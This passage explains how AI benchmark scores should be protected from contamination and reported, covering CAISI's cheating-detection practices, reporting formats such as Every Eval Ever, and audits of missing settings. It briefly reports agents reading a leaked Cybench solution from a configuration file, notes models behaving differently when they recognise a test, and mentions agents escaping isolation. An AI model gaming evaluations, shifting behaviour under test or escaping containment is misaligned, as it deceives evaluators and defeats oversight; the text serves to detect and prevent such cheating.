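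Cutting off the network prevents most lookups. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes its new policy of running coding evaluations fully offline but letting agents in cybersecurity evaluations install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. The list keeps the cybersecurity evaluations more realistic, because security specialists use documentation and online tools in their work, and an agent without them may appear less capable than it is.

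The effect of contamination through network access is also easier to measure than the effect of contamination through training, because an evaluator can run the same model on the same tasks with and without the network and compare the scores. Some of the difference will come from legitimate uses of the network, such as installing packages, so the evaluator has to provide for those another way or read the logs to distinguish them from contamination.

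An offline agent can still find answers left in the test environment. CAISI found that agents had read a Cybench solution in a configuration file. Evaluators can prevent this by deleting such files and any version history that contains the official fix. This is easy once someone has found the leak, but leaks occur in different places in each benchmark.

Transcript review can catch leaks that nobody anticipated. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several language models read each log, given a list of known forms of cheating, examples and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, then had people check the successful ones. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable. But a solution file published for reviewers can end up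 in training data or within an agent's reach, so CAISI suggests releasing such files only on request.

CAISI also recommends stating the rules in the prompt, so that a model does not fail because it misunderstood them, and counting runs that break the rules as failures. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a control, because they work only if the system under test follows them.

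Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, so evaluators need both barriers and outside monitoring. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's developers cannot guarantee in advance that a score is free of acquired answers. Whoever runs the test has to establish that for each run.

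## What must be reported with a score

Suppose a developer tells the bank its model scored 80% on a test of fee questions. The bank can't tell from the number whether the test had 50 items or 5,000, which prompt the developer used, or whether the developer left out three other tests on which the model did badly. It has to rely on what the developer reports with the score.

A report can document four things.

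- **The benchmark:** where the items come from, what they are meant to measure, how the scorer grades answers, and any known defects. This information is the same for every model that takes the test.
- **The run:** the prompt, settings, software, number of trials and results of one particular test.
- **The model:** its exact version, its developer and how the evaluator got access to it.
- **The reasoning from result to claim:** why 80% on these items supports the conclusion that the model can answer customers' questions, and which questions that conclusion leaves out.

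Documenting a test run and showing that the test reflects real use are separate tasks. A developer could publish every setting and reply from a run and still give no reason to think that the test questions resemble customers' emails.

Most reporting standards concentrate on one or two of the four. Model cards describe a model, and BenchmarkCards describe a benchmark. Every Eval Ever (Batzner and colleagues) is a file format for runs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines such run records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. STREAM (August 2025) is a standard for how companies report tests of dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons. Angulo and colleagues offer a form for disclosing how an evaluator handled contamination. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for planning an evaluation and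 registering the plan in advance. NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, includes a part on analysing and reporting results.

| Standard | Main subject | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | The model | A log of each run |
| BenchmarkCards | The benchmark | Any particular run |
| Every Eval Ever | The run | Why the evaluator chose the test |
| Evaluation Cards | The benchmark, the run and the model | Seeds and hardware, in its reproducibility check |
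| STREAM | The run, in tests of dangerous capabilities | Contamination |
| Angulo and colleagues' form | The run and its contamination controls | Whether the scorer works |
| PREP-Eval | The plan and the reasons for it | How the developer trained the model |
| NIST AI 800-2 | The run and the reasoning | Evaluations other than automated benchmarks |

### A run as an Every Eval Ever record

Every Eval Ever stores each run as a file with a fixed structure, so software can read and compare results from different harnesses. Batzner and colleagues developed the structure with feedback from about 150 researchers. They included a field only if a framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected other evaluators to be able to supply it.

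The structure has five blocks. An invented record of the bank's test might look like this.

| Block | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | An independent evaluator ran the test itself |
| Model | examplelab/model-a-2026-10-01, through the developer's hosted service |
| Configuration | Temperature 0, at most 1,024 tokens per reply |
| Results | Accuracy 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher is better, standard error 0.018, 500 items |
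| Items | Link to a companion file with 500 lines, one for each question |

The source block records whether a contributor produced a result or copied it from a paper or leaderboard. It also records whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the person submitting the record.

The model block names the hosted service or, for a model on the evaluator's own machine, the inference engine and its version.

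A contributor who doesn't know a setting leaves its field out of the configuration block, and the record shows that it is missing. Filling in a likely value would be worse. If a leaderboard gave no temperature and the contributor entered 0, later researchers would mistake that guess for a reported value.

The results block includes the metric's direction and range. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity measure, where lower is better, and poor on most programming tests.

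For each item, the companion file records the prompt, the reply, the reference answer, the grade and how the software extracted the answer. For an agent, it records the full sequence of messages and tool calls. Anyone with this file can re-score the run or compare two models item by item.

The format requires very little of this information. A valid record has to identify the source, the evaluation software, the model and the results, but the generation settings and the companion file are optional. Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements minimal because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results. As a result, a valid record may not contain enough detail to repeat the run.

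Once the repository accepts a record, nobody edits it. A contributor who finds an error adds a corrected record that points to the old one, or marks the old one as retracted, so that earlier analyses remain traceable. If two valid records report different scores, like the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, the maintainers don't decide which is right.

For agents, a useful record also includes the scaffold and the cost. On CocoaBench, a benchmark for general digital agents, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but the Codex run cost $111 and the OpenClaw run cost $166. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% with CORE-Agent, higher than Opus 4.5 with the same scaffold, so a table that omitted the scaffolds could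 rank either model first.

### Which fields are missing

By May 2026, the repository held more than 200,000 results from 31 harnesses and other formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues measured how often contributors could fill in each field.

| Field | Average share of records that have it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark data | 96% |
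| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the hosted service) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum reply length | 23% |
| Number of parameters in the model | 3% |

These percentages are averages over the 31 formats, so each format counts equally, however many records it has. Suppose one format has 9,900 records that all lack a temperature, and another has 100 records that all include it. The average over these two formats is 50%, although only 1% of the records have a temperature.

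The difference is large in the real data too. The inference platform appears in 27% of records when the rate is averaged over formats, but in fewer than 2% when every record counts equally. About 71% of the records come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and papers don't give their settings in a form that software can easily collect. A missing platform isn't always a fault, since an evaluator who runs a model locally should name the inference engine instead.

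Reuel and colleagues used the same repository for their own audit. Their corpus has about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their three most striking percentages each have a different denominator.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric path |
| Only one party has reported results | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
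| Organisations' scores differ by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups with scores from several organisations |

#### Missing settings

A metric path specifies what a score refers to. It has five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the collection that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. Results on two parts of one benchmark therefore have different metric paths. Reuel and colleagues found, for example, that a reported score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" was its accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis.

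The basic settings are temperature and maximum reply length, plus the harness, evaluation plan and run limits for agents. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of combinations, maximum length from 95.6%, and the evaluation plan and run limits from every agent result.

The 96.5% describes the corpus, which may contain less than evaluators published. If a paper gives the temperature in an appendix and the contributor copied only its results table, the setting counts as missing. The figure therefore probably overestimates how many evaluators did not publish their settings, but it is a fair measure of how often someone who finds a score in a public collection cannot see how the evaluator obtained it. The test is lenient in another respect, because a record with both settings passes even if it lacks the prompt template, the seed and the hardware.

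#### Single reports and conflicting ones

When only one party has reported a result, readers have nothing to check it against. About 900 of the 49,865 pairs had results from more than one party, and 7.2% of these had scores that differed by more than the threshold.

The 51.9% comes from a smaller set, the 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the threshold. The two percentages are far apart because they are based on different units. When two parties report different metrics for the same benchmark, there may be no scores to compare.

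The 181 groups don't show that half of all published scores are wrong, because they are a tiny part of the corpus and organisations don't choose at random which models to test again. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. In the earlier example on the variance of a score, a model's result on a fixed set of 100 items had a standard error of 4.1 points per run. Two such runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 points about 39% of the time. Some of the 94 conflicts could be due to chance, and readers could see which if evaluators published error bars.

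#### Thin descriptions of benchmarks

Reuel and colleagues also tried to fill in a 28-field description of each benchmark. The median benchmark had three fields filled (10.7%). Fields for the score were nearly always filled, while those for the benchmark's goals, intended uses and limitations were mostly empty.

This result partly reflects how they collected the descriptions, which came from a system that generates benchmark cards automatically. The system had produced cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably had no card. Its developers may have described it well in a paper that the system had not processed.

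### What official and voluntary rules ask for

NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. Princeton University's comment on the draft describes three practices for analysis and reporting.

Practice 3.1, on statistical analysis, calls for evaluators to quantify uncertainty, with the caveat that the prompt format or the task environment may add variation that the analysis doesn't capture. Practice 3.2, on sharing details and data, suggests reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 calls for evaluators to qualify their claims.

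For the bank, an unqualified claim would be "the model answers 80% of fee questions correctly". A qualified one would be "in one run with this prompt, the model correctly answered 80% of 500 questions written from our price list (95% interval 76% to 83%), and we did not test complaints or disputed charges". From the second version, a manager can see that the test doesn't cover most of what customers write about.

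The Princeton researchers want evaluators to go further and report how much results vary between runs on each task, how they change when someone rewords the instructions, and how bad the worst failures are. They also want evaluators to state whether a claim is about an agent that works alone or one whose work a person checks. This distinction matters because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful for assisting a bank clerk but too unreliable to replace one.

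Canada's innovation department, ISED, gives similar advice for all kinds of evaluation. *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 right may be no better. A paired comparison might still show a difference between them, which is another reason to publish results for each item.

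The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to label each log with the purpose of the run, such as debugging, development or the final test. Without labels, someone looking at ten runs of one benchmark can't tell whether the evaluator reported the planned final run or the highest-scoring one. The Network also asks evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on.

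#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes stronger demands. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the model's behaviour in the test and not a flaw in the method. External validity means the result carries over to conditions outside the test. Carro and colleagues add that signatories must conduct state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the systemic risk in question, with designs that draw on independent sources of information.

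A scorer that rejects correct answers threatens internal validity, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test threatens external validity. A developer can't demonstrate either kind of validity with a list of settings. The developer needs to explain how the result supports the claim, which most of the standards in the table leave to the evaluator.

The Code's requirements apply only to the companies that sign it, and signing is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, whether or not they have signed the Code. A developer that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. NIST AI 800-2, the Canadian advice, the International Network's guide, STREAM, PREP-Eval and the two reporting formats are not binding, although a customer could make any of them a condition of a contract.

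A developer can meet a duty to produce reproducible results without letting the public reproduce them, for example by giving a regulator the full logs and publishing only a summary.

#### STREAM and reports on dangerous capabilities

Companies often publish dangerous capability test results in the report that accompanies a new model, and cite them when arguing that the model is safe to release. STREAM is meant to make those reports consistent. Besides elicitation, it covers the number of runs and the statistical variation, so Angulo and colleagues leave those two out of their own form.

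In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared the chemical and biological benchmark results in recent model reports with the STREAM standard. Such comparisons depend on readers judging what each report discloses, and Angulo and colleagues later measured how closely two readers' judgements agree.

### Registering the plan before the results

Complete records of every published run can still mislead if the evaluator chose which runs to publish after seeing the scores. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and each scores higher on ten by chance. If one developer publishes only the ten on which its model scored higher, that model appears consistently better, even though every published number is correct and reproducible.

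Carro and colleagues argue that readers of current reports can't rule this out. They looked at recent system cards (reports that accompany a model's release) from some of the largest developers. The cards gave very little information about why the developer chose the benchmarks it reported or whether it had run others. The usual justification for a benchmark was its popularity.

The proposed remedy is preregistration, which is common in medicine and psychology. Under PREP-Eval, the evaluator sets the goals, designs the evaluation, writes a project plan and registers it before running the tests. The evaluator may change the plan later but must document and justify each change. In the example, a registered list of 20 benchmarks would show that ten results were missing. The International Network goes further and recommends drafting the report of results before anyone starts work with the model.

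Angulo and colleagues' own audit illustrates the benefit of registration. They registered three predictions, and the data supported one. For instance, they expected system cards to describe elicitation more fully than benchmark papers, but found the opposite. Without the registration, they could have claimed that they had expected this result. They also list their departures from the plan. For example, they did not recode nine pilot documents after changing the instructions.

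A developer can get around registration by testing its unreleased model in private, seeing which benchmarks it does well on, and then registering a plan to run those. Registration works better for outside evaluators who have no access to the model until the plan is fixed. So far it is rare in either case. The field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark in Reuel and colleagues' corpus.

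### Objections to fuller reporting

#### It costs too much

Small evaluators have little time to document their evaluations, and the International Network concedes that nobody has settled which items they should record first. But most of the information is already in the harness's output files. The Every Eval Ever converter for lm-eval reads the model, date, software version, temperature, length limit and standard errors from these files and produces a finished record. Converters for HELM and Inspect do the same, and contributors have written others for public leaderboards.

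Repeating lost work can cost far more. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their repository would cost about $221,000, or 96 cents each, assuming 1,000 short questions per evaluation, a mid-priced model and an LLM judge. With the cheapest model and no judge, the total would be about $4,100. These figures leave out agents, long reasoning and repeated runs, all of which cost much more.

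Conversion can only copy what the harness saved, and it can miss details such as the hosting company in the HELM rerun. The evaluator's reasons for choosing a benchmark don't appear in any log, so someone still has to write them down.

#### The test items have to stay secret

Some evaluators have good reasons not to publish their items. Publication risks contamination, and a question about making a weapon may be dangerous in itself. ISED accepts both reasons and adds that instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards could help attackers. It recommends that evaluators withhold such material but explain how they built and checked the dataset, using invented examples if necessary. It also says they may have to withhold a large share of the items to limit contamination, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data.

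Evaluators who keep their test questions private should still report the temperature, the number of trials and the error bars, because they can publish nearly everything about a run without revealing the questions.

#### The details are commercially confidential

This argument has some force for a developer's training data or private tools, but much less for the settings that are most often missing. On many hosted models, any customer can choose the temperature and the maximum reply length, so a developer reveals little by stating which values it used.

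Angulo and colleagues' form allows for information that must stay confidential. It has four fields: scores for subgroups of items, the elicitation budget, contamination controls, and whether others can generate new versions of the test. For each of the five types of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An evaluator who enters "unknown" should add whether nobody outside the developer could find out, the evaluator didn't check, or the answer is confidential.

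Answering "unknown" with a reason is better than leaving a blank, which could mean yes, no or unknown. An outside evaluator can't search a commercial model's training data, so a form that demanded a yes or no would push honest evaluators into guessing. However, evaluators might answer "unknown" to everything because it is convenient. Requiring a reason limits this somewhat, because evaluators can always check for some types of contamination by reading their own transcripts or rewording their own items. For those types, "unknown" usually means that the evaluator didn't look.

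#### Nobody fills in checklists

Reuel and colleagues raise this objection themselves, arguing that evaluators have never widely adopted forms they must complete by hand, because the forms repeat work already done for model cards. Their system therefore fills in what it can from existing sources, accepts partial records and shows readers what is missing. It does not assign grades or set a pass mark.

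Automatic filling reduces the effort of reporting but doesn't give evaluators a motive to report. It works for fields that some other document already contains. The two fields that depend most on extra effort, the registered plan and the maintenance status of a benchmark, were empty throughout the corpus. If customers and regulators don't ask for such information, showing that it is missing may change little. Angulo and colleagues also see a risk that evaluators will write "controlled" in every box without evidence. Their form can't prevent false claims, although it does make missing ones easy to notice.

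### Whether two auditors would agree

If reporting becomes a requirement, someone has to decide whether a given report meets it. Angulo and colleagues tested how reliably people can do this. Two coders who had no part in designing the form used a written manual to assess 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. In each document, they found the first capability score and rated eight kinds of disclosure about it as full, partial, absent or not applicable.

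The researchers calculated agreement between the two coders on 29 of the documents, leaving out the pilot documents the coders had practised on and any that either coder had excluded. They used a version of Cohen's kappa that treats "full" versus "partial" as a smaller disagreement than "full" versus "absent". Across the eight kinds of disclosure, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder judged five documents a second time, and the kappa between that coder's first and second judgements was 0.84.

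| Disclosure | Same judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for subgroups | 45% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 48% | 0.10 |
| Contamination from source documents | 79% | 0.00 |
| Answers acquired during the run | 55% | 0.24 |
| Whether others can regenerate the test | 59% | 0.35 |

The zero in the third row means that the study had too few positive cases to test agreement on this type of contamination. Almost no document mentioned it, so both coders entered "absent" nearly every time, and chance alone would explain most of their agreement. The low values for subgroups and for acquired answers, however, show a problem, because a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to rare categories was also low for both.

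Many disagreements were about how strictly to apply a question or whether it applied. All 12 system cards contained something about elicitation, but none met the manual's standard for full disclosure, which required an identifiable harness and at least two further details, such as the budget and the number of attempts. An auditor could therefore pass or fail all 12, depending on how strict they were. On the question about answers acquired during a run, 10 of the 18 remaining disagreements were about whether it applied to the test.

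The coders also picked different scores to judge in 10 of the 35 documents that both included. Some of their disagreements may therefore come from judging different tests. Anyone auditing a system card with dozens of results faces the same risk. With only one pair of coders, the study can't show whether the manual was unclear or these two people read it differently.

A regulator should not rely on one person's reading of a company's report. A requirement to "describe the elicitation budget" is too vague to enforce consistently. It is easier to check whether a report states the harness version, the number of attempts and the token limit, and software can do this if each answer has its own field in a form. It also helps if the evaluator fills in the form, because the evaluator knows which harness it used, while an auditor has to infer it.

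Even with explicit rules, a careful evaluator can make a wrong entry. In one of Angulo and colleagues' worked examples, the evaluator had disconnected the network, reviewed the transcripts, and marked acquired answers as "controlled". But nobody had monitored the boundary of the test environment from outside, so the correct entry is "unknown" under the rule that the researchers wrote after the audit. They have not yet tested whether the new rules improve agreement.

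Of the 38 documents that remained in the audit after the researchers settled which ones to include, 39% fully disclosed scores for subgroups, 13% the elicitation budget, and 11% whether others can regenerate the test. None addressed all five types of contamination. These rates are approximate because the coders often disagreed, and one of the researchers settled the disputed cases. The researchers published the range of rates that other decisions could have produced, which for subgroup scores is 14% to 51%.

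### Who ran the test

A developer testing its own model has full access to it and an interest in a good result, while an outside evaluator usually has less of both. Reuel and colleagues compared the two on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Both figures are poor, but the outside evaluators' records would be more useful to anyone trying to repeat a result.

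Most single-party results in the corpus come from someone other than the developer. Developer-only results were most common on benchmarks for agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). For most models and benchmarks, then, no one has made a second measurement. Agent benchmarks need one most, because their scores depend heavily on the scaffold and computing resources.

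These labels are based on what evaluators say about themselves, and "independent" can cover many arrangements, including ones where the evaluator depends on the developer for payment or early access to the model. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge whether they need a test by another evaluator.

Outside evaluators may also have to omit material from their published reports. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, which gets enough to understand the result; governments and other trusted bodies, which can receive sensitive details under suitable controls; and the developer, which gets the full findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix. A short public report may therefore accompany a much longer confidential one. Readers can interpret the gaps only if the report states what kind of material is missing and who decided to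 remove it, because an evaluator might withhold a method for bypassing safeguards to protect the public, or a developer might remove an embarrassing score to protect itself.
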